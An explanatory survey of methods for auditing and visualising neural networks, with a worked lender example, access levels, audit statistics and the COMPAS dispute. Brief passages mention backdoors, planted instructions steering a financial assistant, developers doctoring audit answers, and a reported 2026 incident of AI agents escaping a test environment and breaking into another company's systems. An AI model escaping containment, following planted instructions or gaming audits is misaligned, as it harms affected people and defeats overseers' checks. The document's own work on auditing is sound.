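# Auditing and Visualising Neural Networks: Methods for Algorithmic Transparency and Their Use in Law

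## What it means to make a neural network inspectable

Algorithmic transparency aims to let people find out what an automated system does and why. Banks, employers, courts and online platforms use such systems to score, rank and filter people. Many of these systems are neural networks, programs whose behaviour comes from numbers that a computer adjusted while working through examples, so there is no list of rules for an outsider to request. Auditing and visualisation are two ways to inspect them. An audit is a structured examination of a system against a stated question or standard, such as whether a lender treats men and women alike. Visualisation turns the numbers inside a network, or the pattern of its results, into pictures that a person can explore. Auditing comes from social science and civil-rights campaigning, while visualisation comes from engineers who wanted their models to work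 better. Laws that require explanations of some automated decisions have given both a new use.

### A lender's network

A neural network passes its inputs, which are numbers, through layers of simple units. Each unit multiplies the numbers it receives by its weights, adds up the results (often with a constant) and applies a simple function to the sum. The result, called the unit's activation, goes on to the next layer, and the last layer produces the output. During training, an automatic procedure compares the network's outputs with known answers and adjusts the weights to reduce the error. After training, the weights stay fixed, while the activations change with each new input. *Visual Analytics in Deep Learning* (Hohman, Kahng and colleagues, 2018), a survey of visual tools for neural networks, describes activations as the network's internal representation of the data it has just received.

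A hypothetical lender uses a neural network small enough to work through by hand. Its three inputs are the applicant's income *i* (in tens of thousands of euros), the number of missed payments *m*, and a risk rating *p* for the applicant's postcode. Two units sit between the inputs and the output.

h1 = max(0, i − 2m)

h2 = max(0, p − 1)

score = 2·h1 − h2

The expression max(0, x) equals x if x is above zero, and zero otherwise. The lender approves a loan when the score is 4 or more. Here is the arithmetic for an applicant the lender rejects and a reference applicant it approves.

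| | Refused applicant | Reference applicant |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs | i = 2, m = 2, p = 2 | i = 4, m = 0, p = 1 |
| h1 | max(0, 2 − 4) = 0 | max(0, 4 − 0) = 4 |
| h2 | max(0, 2 − 1) = 1 | max(0, 1 − 1) = 0 |
| Score | 2·0 − 1 = −1 | 2·4 − 0 = 8 |
| Decision | refusal | approval |

Somebody at the lender chose the cut-off of 4, which is not part of the network but matters as much as any weight. Vecchione, Barocas and Levy (2021), in *Algorithmic Auditing and Social Justice*, recount a dispute over such a number. The American Civil Liberties Union showed that Amazon's face recognition product wrongly matched 28 members of Congress to mugshots. Amazon objected that the testers had ignored its recommended confidence threshold of 99 percent for public safety work. The testers replied that they had used 80 percent because it was the default, and so probably what real users would get.

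### Why the weights do not give the reason

The lender's network has five weights, one constant and a cut-off, all visible, but working out from them why the lender refused the applicant is harder than it looks. The postcode alone does not explain the refusal, although the postcode unit is the only one with an activation above zero. Lowering *p* to 1 raises the score only to 0, four points short of the cut-off. Raising income *i* from 2 to 3 does not change the score at all, despite income's positive weight, because h1 is max(0, 3 − 4), which is still 0. The same extra 10,000 euros would raise the reference applicant's score from 8 to 10. The effect of a weight depends on the other inputs, which differ from person to person.

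Lillicrap and Kording (2019), in *What does it mean to understand a neural network?*, point out that fewer than 100 lines of code can define a network that learns to recognise objects, and that after training it has millions of weights. Anyone with the trained network's file can list every weight and repeat every calculation. Yet Lillicrap and Kording know of nobody who can explain how such a network tells a cat from a dog, except by pointing to its weights.

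They argue that these networks cannot be reduced to a few simple rules. Tic-tac-toe has 255,168 possible games, but a player needs only three rules to never lose. Nobody has found a comparably short recipe for Go, despite a long history of instructional books. Researchers have tried to shrink networks trained on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, but cannot readily get below about 100,000 adjustable numbers, and even the shrunken networks are not readable by humans. On this view, the cause is that the world is full of arbitrary detail (balloons are rubber or foil, and clowns hold them), and a network that performs well has to store a great deal of it.

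Some of this is conjecture, and Lillicrap and Kording accept that someone may yet find an intermediate language that describes trained networks compactly. They also require a description that is both short enough to grasp and complete enough to work, which is much more than a person needs to contest one refusal.

Conventional code has a milder form of the same problem. *Auditing Algorithms* (Sandvig, Hamilton and colleagues, 2014) notes that no disclosed program will contain a line telling it to discriminate against people who are not white. It gives the example of Reddit, a discussion site that publishes most of its code. Expert programmers disagreed publicly about what one part of the published ranking formula did, and an important tactic for investigating it was to feed in data and look at the output. Sandvig and colleagues conclude that harmful discrimination may result from an algorithm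 and its data together, in which case the code alone will not show it.

### Transparency, explanation, audit and accountability

People use these four words almost interchangeably, and they come apart quite easily.

Transparency means disclosing information about an algorithm. The phrase "algorithmic transparency" dates from at least May 2014, when Sandvig and colleagues used it. Many accounts credit it to Nicholas Diakopoulos and Michael Koliska, who in 2016 published research on what news organisations could reveal about the algorithms they use, from the data and the model to the interface. In October 2014 the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), an American campaign group, urged the member countries of the OECD to endorse algorithmic transparency. EPIC (2014) defined it as the principle that data processes affecting individuals should be public, and EPIC (2015) announced a programme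 under that name. Regulators had required this kind of disclosure decades earlier. In the 1970s and early 1980s American Airlines ran SABRE, a booking system that listed flights from several airlines, and tuned the display to favour its own. In 1984, as Sandvig and colleagues recount, the US Civil Aeronautics Board required booking systems to give anyone who asked the criteria for ordering flights and the weight of each.

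Disclosure has drawbacks. *Algorithmic Accountability Reporting* (Diakopoulos, 2013) lists the exposure of trade secrets, the risk that people will game a published formula, and the effort needed to understand one. Reddit keeps part of its voting code secret to deter spammers.

*Accountability of AI Under the Law* (Doshi-Velez, Kortz and colleagues, 2017) defines an explanation as a description, in terms a human can interpret, of how a decision-maker went from a particular set of inputs to a particular conclusion. It should let someone work out how far a given input influenced the result: which factors mattered most, whether changing one would have changed the decision, or why two similar cases came out differently. The paper distinguishes explanation from transparency, arguing that a machine's decision can be explained without tracing every bit through the machine, just as a human decision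 can be explained without tracing signals through neurons. To check whether race affected a loan decision, for example, an investigator can submit the same application with only the race changed. A different answer is evidence that race played a part, and the test doesn't require the lender to disclose its code.

Doshi-Velez and colleagues are fairly optimistic that AI systems can provide the explanations the law requires of human decision-makers. Their optimism is most convincing when the inputs have names, as the lender's do. They concede that explanation is harder with raw data such as photographs, where testing for gender bias would require a second face identical to the first except in gender. Explanations also often come from a separate program built to describe the model, and its description can be wrong.

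*The right to audit and power asymmetries in algorithm auditing* (2023) cites a common definition of auditing by Mittelstadt, "a process of investigating the functionality and impact of decision-making algorithms". It also cites his distinction between functionality audits, which examine how an algorithm works, and impact audits, which check its outputs for bias and distortion. Vecchione and colleagues complain that people now call almost any empirical study of an algorithm an audit, including ordinary measurements of accuracy. An audit needs a stated question or standard, because without one nobody can say whether the system passed.

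An organisation is accountable for a system when it has to answer for what the system does and faces consequences, usually blame and compensation, if its answer is poor. Accountability does not require an explanation. Under strict liability, a rule that Doshi-Velez and colleagues cite from American product law, a manufacturer must pay for injuries caused by a badly designed product, regardless of how it chose the design. An organisation can also be transparent without being accountable. The invented lender could publish its weights, tell each applicant which inputs counted and let researchers test the network, and still face no consequences for a bad refusal. *Seeing without knowing*, a critique of the transparency ideal, warns against assuming that anyone who can see a system knows how it works and can govern it.

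### From housing tests to algorithm audits

In the 1940s and 1950s, American civic groups worked with researchers to document racial discrimination. Civil rights statutes did not yet protect the people affected, so the groups relied on persuasion, for which they needed facts. Vecchione and colleagues begin the history of the audit study with this work, in which communities collected much of the data themselves. Sandvig and colleagues begin it in the 1970s, when economists at the US Department of Housing and Urban Development developed large studies of housing discrimination. The two accounts differ mostly over whether to begin with the practice or the formal method.

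In those housing studies, pairs of testers, matched as closely as possible except for race, looked for homes, and researchers compared how landlords and agents treated them. But matched testers still differ in ways other than race, and a tester who expects discrimination may subtly provoke it. Researchers therefore moved towards correspondence studies, which replace testers with written applications. In the best-known one, Bertrand and Mullainathan answered over 1,300 job advertisements with four résumés each, varying the names to signal race, and employers called back the apparently Black applicants clearly less often. Correspondence studies give researchers more control but show them less of the hiring process. Vecchione and colleagues cite an analysis of more than 100 audit studies of racial discrimination in hiring, which found substantial further discrimination after the callback, although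 only 13 of the studies followed applicants as far as a job offer.

Sandvig and colleagues proposed applying the method to internet platforms in 2014. The housing researchers wanted to know how common discrimination was among landlords, and no single landlord mattered much to them. An algorithm belongs to one company, so auditing it is closer to investigating that company, which is likely to resist. Journalists had already started auditing algorithms. Diakopoulos describes reporters varying a system's inputs and studying its outputs, reasoning that they could do this even with a black box. In 2021, Metaxa, Park and colleagues, including two of the 2014 authors, published a monograph on the approach, also called *Auditing Algorithms*.

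### Pictures for the people who build networks

Engineers worried instead that their networks did not work well enough, and they could not see why. The survey by Hohman and colleagues traces attempts to visualise what happens inside a network back to Craven and Shavlik in 1992, followed by an interactive tool called NVIS in 2001 and Tzeng and Ma's *Opening the black box* in 2005. Interest grew quickly after Zeiler and Fergus published a technique in 2014 that projects the activations of an image network back onto pixels. Engineers could then see what a layer had learned to respond to, and fix the network if that was useless.

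Large companies built such tools into their daily work. Google's TensorBoard plots a network's progress during training and draws a diagram of its calculations. Facebook's ActiVis lets engineers compare the activations for one case with those for a subset of cases, defined by an input or a result. An auditor could use it to compare the activations for a refused applicant with those for everyone in the same postcode. ActiVis was not built for that purpose, however, which is a reason for some caution with all such tools. Hohman and colleagues report that few of the tools for developers were widely adopted, that most work from the AI research community included no user studies, and that some of the pictures were striking but not fully understandable to viewers. An engineer misled by a picture will probably discover the error in the next training run, but a person contesting a refusal does not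 have that opportunity.

The two traditions had begun to overlap by 2018. One of the survey's examples is an interactive article about a bank that grants loans based on a single credit score, where readers can explore how different cut-offs make the lending fair or unfair.

### Three questions to put to the lender

Someone inspecting the lender's network might want to know how it treats different groups, why one person got a particular result, or what it computes internally. Evidence that answers one of these questions can be nearly useless for answering another.

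An auditor can see how the network treats groups only by comparing many applicants. The network never receives anyone's ethnicity, but if one ethnic group lives mostly where *p* is high, h2 will still take points off its members. Doshi-Velez and colleagues note that some discrimination appears only in aggregate, and that aggregate evidence cannot be used to assign blame for any one decision. For example, a lender could approve two groups at identical rates and still have refused this applicant for a bad reason.

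An explanation of why this applicant scored −1 applies to one set of inputs and may not hold for anyone else. With the same network and weights, one person's score may be low because of missed payments and another's because of low income.

The internal question is how the network gets from inputs to score, and outputs alone cannot settle it. Suppose a rival lender computes max(0, 2i − 4m) in its first unit and gives that unit a weight of 1 instead of 2. The two networks give every possible applicant the same score, but for the reference applicant the first unit reads 8 in the rival's network and 4 in the original. Outsiders can also misidentify which inputs a system uses. During the 2012 American presidential campaign, the news organisation ProPublica collected thousands of the Obama campaign's emails, surveyed their recipients, and reported in one case that the campaign was targeting by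 age. Diakopoulos relates that ProPublica later learned the campaign had used donation history, which correlated with age. The reporters could see the emails but could not choose the system's inputs. Someone able to do so would have caught the mistake by changing age and donation history separately. Reading h1 and h2 still requires access to the network itself, which companies with trade secrets to protect seldom volunteer.

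## Choosing the audit question and getting the access it needs

An applicant may reasonably suspect that the lender marks people down for where they live, but an auditor must turn that complaint into a claim that could prove false before testing it. *Actionable Meta-Requirements for AI Robustness Auditing* (Owotogbe, Nasiri and colleagues, 2026) describes the parts of such a claim for robustness audits, which check whether a system keeps working when conditions change. The parts are the system or component, the behaviour it should show, the test conditions and an acceptance criterion, meaning the result that counts as a pass. A fairness audit can use the same parts.

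| Part of the claim | For the lender |
|---|---|
| System and version | The network with its present weights and a cut-off of 4 |
| Population | Applicants with no missed payments who earn 20,000 to 40,000 euros |
| Property | The decision stays the same when the postcode rating *p* goes from 1 to 2 and nothing else changes |
| Threshold | At most 1 decision in 100 may change |
| Failure | More than 1 in 100 change; a different score with the same decision does not count |

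With no missed payments, h1 equals *i*, so the score is 2*i* when *p* is 1 and 2*i* − 1 when *p* is 2. The lender therefore approves people with incomes of at least 20,000 euros in the first case and at least 25,000 in the second. Everyone with an income between those thresholds loses the loan because of the postcode. If incomes are spread evenly over the range, that is a quarter of the population, so the lender fails badly.

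The model would pass if the auditor had tested only people earning 30,000 euros or more, since none of their decisions change. It would also pass with a cut-off of 3, which lowers the two income limits to 15,000 and 20,000 euros. If the property required the score to stay the same, the model would fail at any cut-off, because everyone loses a point. The weights are the same in all these cases, so an auditor who settles the claim after seeing the results can get almost any answer.

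*Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy, 2026) describes a real dispute of this kind over COMPAS, a tool that American courts use to predict reoffending. ProPublica reported racial disparities in false positives, meaning people whom the tool wrongly marked as likely to reoffend. The developer replied that the tool was calibrated, so that a given score meant about the same risk in every racial group. The two sides reached opposite conclusions because they applied different standards of fairness.

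An auditor also has to decide who carries the burden of proof. Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, treat an audit as a statistical hypothesis test, in which the auditor starts from a presumption and rejects it only if the evidence against it is strong enough. If the presumption is that the lender complies, the auditor has to prove otherwise. Suppose an auditor tries 100 applications and finds 2 whose decision changes. A lender at the 1 percent limit would produce two or more changes about a quarter of the time, so this is weak evidence of a violation. Twenty changes in 1,000 applications is the same rate, but a lender at the limit would produce that many or more in only about 3 audits out of 1,000. The number of queries a company allows can therefore matter as much as what it lets the auditor see.

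Even a well-built claim can be about the wrong thing. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, warn of "abstraction errors", where an audit is right about the part it examined but misleading about the organisation as a whole. The lender might use a second network for existing customers or move its cut-off a week after the audit, or its loan officers might overrule the score. Cen and Alur point out that New York City's rules on auditing hiring tools leave open whether the audit covers the tool alone or the whole decision process around it.

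### Four kinds of access

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes the kinds of access in the table below. The holders listed mostly follow Vadlamani and colleagues, and the last column applies each kind of access to the lender.

| Access | What the auditor gets | Who usually has it | A claim it can support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black-box | A choice of inputs, and the outputs | Outside researchers, journalists, users | Raising *p* from 1 to 2 turned this approval into a refusal |
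| Grey-box | Some internal information, such as certain activations | Trusted outside evaluators, some regulators | The income unit added nothing to this applicant's score |
| White-box | All weights and activations, and the ability to change them | The developer's own staff, some regulators | A worse postcode rating can never raise anyone's score |
| Outside-the-box | Documents, code, data, internal test results | The developer's staff, and anyone they share it with | The lender checked the postcode input for bias before launch |

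Anyone who can read the formula can see that h2 never falls as *p* rises and that h2 has a weight of −1 in the score, which proves the white-box claim for every possible applicant. A black-box auditor could test 10,000 applicants without finding an exception and still not have ruled one out.

People do not agree on what "grey-box" means. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (Dehghantanha and Homayoun, 2026) uses it for the position of a firm that runs somebody else's model and has the logs, instructions and settings but not the weights. In the paper's hypothetical example, a financial adviser's AI assistant starts steering clients towards a fraudulent product. The adviser's firm can search its logs for tampered documents or planted instructions. The company that built the model can check whether someone poisoned its training data. A regulator who sees only the harmful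 advice has to infer a cause by probing the system, and can report it with much less confidence. Because people use the term differently, an audit report should list what the auditor received.

### Are outputs enough?

Casper and colleagues argue that an auditor who sees only a system's outputs cannot audit it rigorously. A modern AI system accepts far more possible inputs than anyone can try, so the auditor has to guess which ones matter and can easily miss a backdoor, a hidden trigger that someone planted during training. The auditor also cannot tell whether a harmless answer came from the model itself or from a filter around it. A company that knows the test questions can correct those answers without fixing the underlying fault. Explanations based only on outputs often fail to identify real causes and offer little help with repairs.

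White-box access allows stronger tests. An auditor can calculate which small change to an input would push the model hardest towards a failure, instead of searching by trial and error. The auditor can also train the model further on a few harmful examples, which can bring back abilities that the developer thought it had suppressed. Casper and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that may flatter its users' politics. Its outputs can only provide individual cases where it did or did not flatter them. If no classifier could predict from the model's activations whether the user was conservative or liberal, that would be better evidence that the model does not adjust its answers to the user's politics. Casper and colleagues admit that methods for reading activations are imperfect.

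Outside-the-box access also shows auditors where to look. For example, researchers who examined widely used training datasets found hateful and sexually abusive material that others had overlooked.

Much of this evidence comes from attacks on image and language models. It applies less to a network with three inputs, because an auditor can test nearly every realistic combination of their values.

Cen and Alur argue for starting with black-box access, which they regard as the minimum for any audit. The same training data or procedure can produce models that behave differently, so only the finished model gives direct evidence of how the deployed system behaves. They compare black-box testing to crash-testing a car. Black-box testing costs less because the same test still works after the developer redesigns the model, and because auditors need less technical skill. It also exposes fewer trade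 secrets and less private data, and gives attackers less to exploit.

Cen and Alur accept that outputs do not reveal what developers intended or whether they worked responsibly. Around 2017, one formula behind Facebook's news feed gave emoji reactions five times the weight of a "like". The company's own data scientists later found that posts drawing angry reactions were disproportionately likely to contain misinformation, and the public learned of this only from a whistleblower in 2021. If auditors had examined the training objective earlier, Facebook might have had to defend the choice or drop it. Cen and Alur therefore agree with Casper and colleagues that deeper access is useful, but disagree about how much an auditor should get by default.

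Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) studied this experimentally in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* They trained small networks called probes to perform audits, and varied how much of the audited model each probe had access to, how many queries it could use and how large it was.

The first task was to estimate the gap between a model's average predictions for two groups, using 1,650 small models built for the purpose. Giving the probe more access to the models' internals reduced its average error by only 0.01 to 0.03. Using a larger probe reduced the error by 0.02 to 0.10, and with the larger probes, more queries reduced it by 0.04 to 0.10. This makes sense because the gap is a difference between two averages of outputs.

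In the second job, a dishonest developer answered some queries with the model's response to a different input. Goyal and colleagues scored the probes on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Probes given only yes-or-no answers scored about 0.5, however many queries they had. Adding the model's raw score raised the average result by 0.08, adding the layer nearest the output raised it by another 0.06, and adding the layer nearest the input raised it by 0.05 more. Cen and Alur's earlier claim that black-box results are guaranteed to match the system's behaviour in practice holds only if the company answers with the deployed model, which has to be proved separately.

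The last task was to detect lies told by four large language models. On average, probes with access to one internal layer scored slightly higher with 100 transcripts (0.92) than probes with no access to internal layers did with 3,000 (0.90). But with full access and the most data, the average score fell from 0.99 on the kind of lie used in training to 0.67 on other kinds, and for some kinds more access made the results worse.

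Two of the three experiments used artificial data, so the exact numbers are only a rough guide. The advice for auditing the lender is still fairly clear. An auditor who wants to know how the lender treats two groups should negotiate for more queries before asking for the model's weights, but one who suspects the lender of doctoring its answers needs access to the model's internals.

### Access without leaks

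Companies worry that auditors will leak their models. Withholding the weights gives a small model only limited protection, because a competent outsider could use a few dozen queries that return the lender's scores to write a formula that gives the same ones. Goyal and colleagues also cite work in which people extracted training data from large models through ordinary query access. Still, a stolen copy of the weights would be a much bigger loss, and there are several ways to guard against it.

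One option is to let auditors run their own analyses on the company's computers without being able to copy the weights. Casper and colleagues call this "de facto white-box access". In another version, auditors develop their tests on a mock model and mock data, then submit them to run on the real ones. Protecting the weights is difficult because some results that look harmless, such as weights multiplied by activations, may allow someone to reconstruct them.

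The other main option is to bring auditors to the company. The International Atomic Energy Agency already sends more than 300 inspectors into nuclear facilities. Brundage and colleagues suggest borrowing the "clean team" used in company mergers. This team studies confidential material in a closed environment, gives outsiders its conclusions without revealing the secrets, and takes no part in decisions where its knowledge would create a conflict of interest. Software can do part of the same job. The non-profit OpenMined has tested a system with Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute that protects both the model and the auditor's tests, since a company that can watch the tests can prepare for them. The system was tested only on small models not in commercial use.

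Brundage and colleagues found that in December 2025 most evaluators of the leading AI systems had only the access of an ordinary user. They propose four levels of assurance, with cost estimates they call very uncertain. An audit at the lowest level takes a few weeks, relies on queries and a limited set of company documents, and might cost $300,000 to $600,000. The second level takes months, adds some internal access and staff interviews, and might cost $1 million or more. Auditors get full white-box access only from the third level, where an audit lasts years and might cost several million dollars a year. Brundage and colleagues considered an audit at that level very difficult at the time.

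The investigation of a 2026 incident showed how little access an auditor may get even on site. Autonomous OpenAI agents had escaped a test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to Goyal and colleagues, in the only outside investigation, three researchers spent six days at OpenAI's offices. They could pursue seven questions agreed in advance but could not query the main model involved, and OpenAI could remove any non-public information from their report.

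### The tools auditors have

Auditors who are refused access, or who distrust the access they are offered, have to collect evidence themselves. *Towards AI Accountability Infrastructure* (Ojewale, Steed and colleagues, 2024) catalogues 390 tools available to auditors, including checklists and databases as well as software. The researchers gathered the tools from academic studies, news articles, government reports and web searches, and sorted them by the stage of an audit they serve. They also held 27 interviews with 35 practitioners from 24 organisations, including technology companies, newsrooms and government agencies.

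| Stage | Purpose | Tools |
|---|---|---|
| Harms discovery | Find systems and harms worth investigating | 43 |
| Standards | Decide what to measure a system against | 184 |
| Transparency infrastructure | Get data or access through the company | 12 |
| Data collection | Gather evidence independently | 42 |
| Performance analysis | Measure and explain a model's behaviour | 116 |
| Audit communication | Present the results | 2 |
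| Advocacy | Press for changes | 13 |

Most of the tools help someone set a standard or measure a model, and very few help with what comes before or after. The large number of tools for setting standards is a little misleading, because only 8 percent of them included any code or data, and many were statements of principle. Practitioners found some of them too vague to use. For one government auditor, 90 percent of the work was figuring out what the tables and columns in a dataset meant, and no tool in the survey helped with that.

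Companies built three quarters of the tools for getting access through the company, but only 19 percent of those for collecting data independently. Several interviewees distrusted tools that rely on company access, because the company can decide what data to provide. One wanted an independent public archive of the relevant data instead.

For their survey, Ojewale and colleagues found interviewees largely through their own contacts, all in North America and Europe, and searched in English. They stopped adding tools in September 2023, so the counts leave out newer tools, which may have filled some of the gaps.

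### Who the auditor works for

A first-party auditor works for the organisation under audit, a second-party auditor is an outsider the organisation pays, and a third-party auditor has no contract with the organisation. For the lender, these might be its own risk department, a consultancy it hires, and a regulator or newspaper. Cen and Alur call the first two "internal" and "external". Brundage and colleagues use "third party" to include paid outsiders.

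First-party auditors usually have the most access to a system, but their findings convince the fewest people. Verma, Padh and Thelisson (2025) note in *Can AI be Auditable?* that internal audits can improve a system before release, but that the public does not regard them as independent. Organisations carry them out in different ways and rarely share the results.

Second-party auditors depend on their clients for income. Brundage and colleagues cite the accounting scandals at Enron and Wirecard as warnings about auditors who earn most of their revenue from a few large clients. They recommend that auditors disclose their financial ties and wait before moving between audit and industry jobs. They also recommend standard contracts that stop companies from shopping for a lenient auditor. They want someone other than the audited company to pay for audits at the two highest levels of assurance.

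In addition to the problem of money, a company can influence what an auditor publishes. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026) reports that Anthropic and OpenAI have sought significant control over what outside evaluators can publish, because they are concerned about trade secrets. Both companies are expanding their work with such evaluators, but *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (Huo, 2026) reports many questions about the field's independence and the state of its science.

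Government auditors don't need the company's money, but they can face political pressure. PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported that officials at the US government's AI testing centre, an independent division of the Commerce Department, had been asked to report informally to a White House office.

Journalists and academics have the most freedom but usually the least access, and they also run legal risks. In 2021 Facebook disabled the accounts of researchers who were studying its advertising with data that users had donated. Facebook suggested that a privacy agreement with the Federal Trade Commission required this, and backed down when the commission called the statement inaccurate. A journalist whom Ojewale and colleagues interviewed still preferred to work from outside. The journalist said that inside access "can actually be a trap" because it gives such a limited view, whereas the outputs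 are what affect people's lives.

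## Testing the system from outside with matched inputs and group statistics

An auditor with nothing more than the lender's application form can still run a proper audit. The work goes in this order:

1. Choose a design, meaning a way to submit inputs and collect outputs.
2. Draw a sample of applicants, real or invented, that resembles the population in the claim.
3. Fix the metric and the result that will count as a failure.
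4. Submit the applications and log every answer with its date and the version of the system.
5. Test whether chance could easily have produced the difference.
6. Report the range of differences that fit the data, as well as the best estimate.

### Choosing a design

Sandvig and colleagues describe five audit designs. One is to read the platform's code, but they expect to learn little from it. The other four collect evidence from outside the platform.

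In a scraping audit, a program sends a site repeated requests and saves the replies. A journalist at *The Atlantic* did this with Netflix's web addresses and found 76,897 film categories. Scraping shows what a site contains, but it is hard to establish causes because the researcher assigns nothing at random. Sites usually forbid scraping in their terms of service, and in 2014 one of the four researchers had just received legal advice that it was almost certainly illegal under American computer-crime law.

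Volunteers can also report or share what a site showed them. This does not disturb the site, but people misremember, and they are reluctant to hand over financial or medical details. The volunteers must include enough of the people the system might treat badly, and recruiting them can be expensive.

Researchers who want more control can run a sock-puppet audit, in which software operates false accounts that differ in the trait under study. The trait can be one that real people would rather not discuss, such as HIV status or poverty. The false data might disturb the system, and the company might claim that it caused harm. Sandvig and colleagues preferred a crowdsourced audit, in which many paid or volunteer testers do the same job by hand, because a person using a website is unlikely to break rules against automated access. But a false loan application may be fraud whether a person or software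 submits it, so the auditor would probably need the lender's consent or a regulator's authority.

Testing with false identities is deceptive and wastes innocent people's time. In 2001 a business professor at Columbia University wrote to New York restaurants with an invented story of food poisoning, and the owners of two dozen of them sued. Sandvig and colleagues think the deception is acceptable only when the question is important enough.

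### What 400 decisions can show

Suppose the auditor obtains the lender's decisions on 200 applicants from each of two ethnic groups. The lender approved 120 applicants (60 percent) in the first group and 90 (45 percent) in the second. The impact ratio is a group's rate of favourable outcomes divided by the highest rate of any group, here 0.45 / 0.60 = 0.75. American employment regulators have long used a "four-fifths rule", which treats a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign. New York City's bias-audit law for hiring tools also uses impact ratios.

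A two-proportion test compares the gap with the gap that chance tends to produce. If the groups really had the same approval rate, the best estimate of it would be 210 out of 400, or 0.525. The test divides the observed gap by its typical random variation:

z = (0.60 − 0.45) / √(0.525 × 0.475 × (1/200 + 1/200)) = 0.15 / 0.05 = 3.0

By convention, a z above 1.96 counts as statistically significant, because chance alone would give a gap that large less than 5 percent of the time. The table compares this audit with one that finds the same rates among 20 applicants per group. The method used to calculate a 95 percent interval captures the true value in about 95 audits out of 100.

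| | 200 per group | 20 per group |
|---|---|---|
| Approvals | 120 and 90 | 12 and 9 |
| Impact ratio | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| z | 3.0 | 0.95 |
| Chance of a gap this large if the true rates are equal | about 1 in 370 | about 1 in 3 |
| 95% interval for the gap | 5 to 25 points | −16 to 46 points |
| 95% interval for the impact ratio | 0.62 to 0.91 | 0.41 to 1.37 |

With the larger audit, the auditor can say that the lender approves the second group less often and that chance is a poor explanation for the difference. The auditor still cannot claim that the true ratio is below 0.8, because the interval extends to 0.91. The audit also does not establish the cause, since the second group might have lower incomes or more missed payments.

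The smaller audit is too imprecise to show whether the lender treats the groups differently, because its data are consistent with both a gap of 46 percentage points against the second group and a gap of 16 points in its favour. An auditor needs about 173 applicants per group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a true gap of 15 points at these rates. It is better to calculate this number before collecting data.

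The choice of metric can also hide a gap. If the lender approved 98 percent of one group and 95 percent of the other, the impact ratio would be 0.97, close to parity, but the lender would be refusing the second group two and a half times as often as the first.

Matched pairs avoid the problem of different incomes. The auditor submits each of 200 applications twice, once with a postcode rating *p* of 1 and once with 2. Suppose the lender approves 120 of the first versions and 90 of the second, and every changed decision is from approval to refusal. These are the same approval counts as before, but now only the postcode can explain the gap. McNemar's test, the usual test for pairs, excludes the 170 pairs in which both versions got the same decision and measures whether the changes in the other 30 go mostly in one direction. Its statistic is (|30 − 0| − 1)² / 30 = 28, against a threshold of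 3.84 for significance at 5 percent. The unmatched audit's z of 3.0, when squared, gives only 9 on this scale.

Because the lender's network is fixed, a single pair with different decisions proves that the postcode can cause a loan to be refused. The auditor needs the other 199 pairs to estimate how often this happens.

### COMPAS and the choice of fairness measure

The best-known outside audit, described in ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*, used public records rather than queries to the system. Through a records request, reporters got the scores of all 18,610 people whom Broward County, Florida, had assessed in 2013 and 2014. They kept the 11,757 assessed before trial and matched them to court records by name and date of birth. In a random check of 400 cases, 3.75 percent of the matches were wrong. The reporters counted people as reoffenders if police arrested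 them for a new crime within two years, and treated any score of 5 or more out of 10 as "higher risk". Their comparison of prediction errors covered 7,214 people.

| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Share who reoffended | 51% | 39% |
| Non-reoffenders with a higher-risk score (false positives) | 44.9% | 23.5% |
| Reoffenders with a low score (false negatives) | 28.0% | 47.7% |
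| Share of higher-risk defendants who reoffended | 63% | 59% |

ProPublica also adjusted for age, sex, prior crimes and later arrests, and reported that Black defendants were still 45 percent more likely than white defendants to get a higher-risk score.

In *Response to ProPublica*, the developer, Northpointe, argues that the reporters misspecified their regressions and chose error statistics that ignore the groups' different rates of reoffending. Northpointe prefers predictive parity, which requires the figures in the last row of the table to be about equal.

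Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, proved that a tool cannot satisfy both sides when the groups reoffend at different rates. Let R be the share of a group that reoffends (the base rate), V the share of higher-risk people who reoffend, and N the share of reoffenders whom the tool misses. The tool then correctly flags a share R(1 − N) of the group. For every correct flag there are (1 − V)/V wrong ones. Dividing the wrong flags by the share of people who do not reoffend, 1 − R, gives

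false positive rate = R/(1 − R) × (1 − V)/V × (1 − N)

Suppose a tool is equally reliable for both groups, with V at 60 percent and N at 35 percent. The false positive rate is then 45 percent for a group with a base rate of 51 percent, but 28 percent for a group with a base rate of 39 percent. With these base rates, the false positive rates can be equal only if V or N differs between the groups.

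Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar result for scores without a cut-off. Their three conditions are that a given score corresponds to the same probability of reoffending in each group, that reoffenders have the same average score across groups, and that non-reoffenders have the same average score across groups. All three can hold only if the groups have equal base rates or the tool predicts perfectly, and they can hold approximately only if one of those cases is nearly true. The proof also applies to a human judge who assigns probabilities.

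Some imbalance is mathematically unavoidable, but it need not be as large as 45 percent against 23 percent. Part of that gap arises because COMPAS missed so many white reoffenders. Chouldechova also found a significant imbalance at a cut-off of 7, which some critics preferred because they considered ProPublica's too low. The base rates may be misleading too, because they count arrests. If police arrest Black people more readily for the same conduct, the difference in actual reoffending is smaller than the arrest figures suggest. An auditor therefore has to state which measure they are using and justify the choice. Someone who would not have reoffended has good reason to care most about false positives, while a judge may want a score of 7 to mean the same thing for everyone.

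An auditor of the lender would struggle to calculate any of these error rates, because they depend on who would have repaid, and nobody finds that out about an applicant who never got the loan. Approval rates and matched pairs avoid this problem because they require only the lender's decisions.

### Gender Shades and the companies' response

To test commercial systems that label a face as male or female, Buolamwini and Gebru (2018), in *Gender Shades*, built a balanced sample of photographs instead of matched pairs, because no two faces differ only in skin colour. They found the existing test collections unsuitable. In two they examined, 80 and 86 percent of the people had lighter skin.

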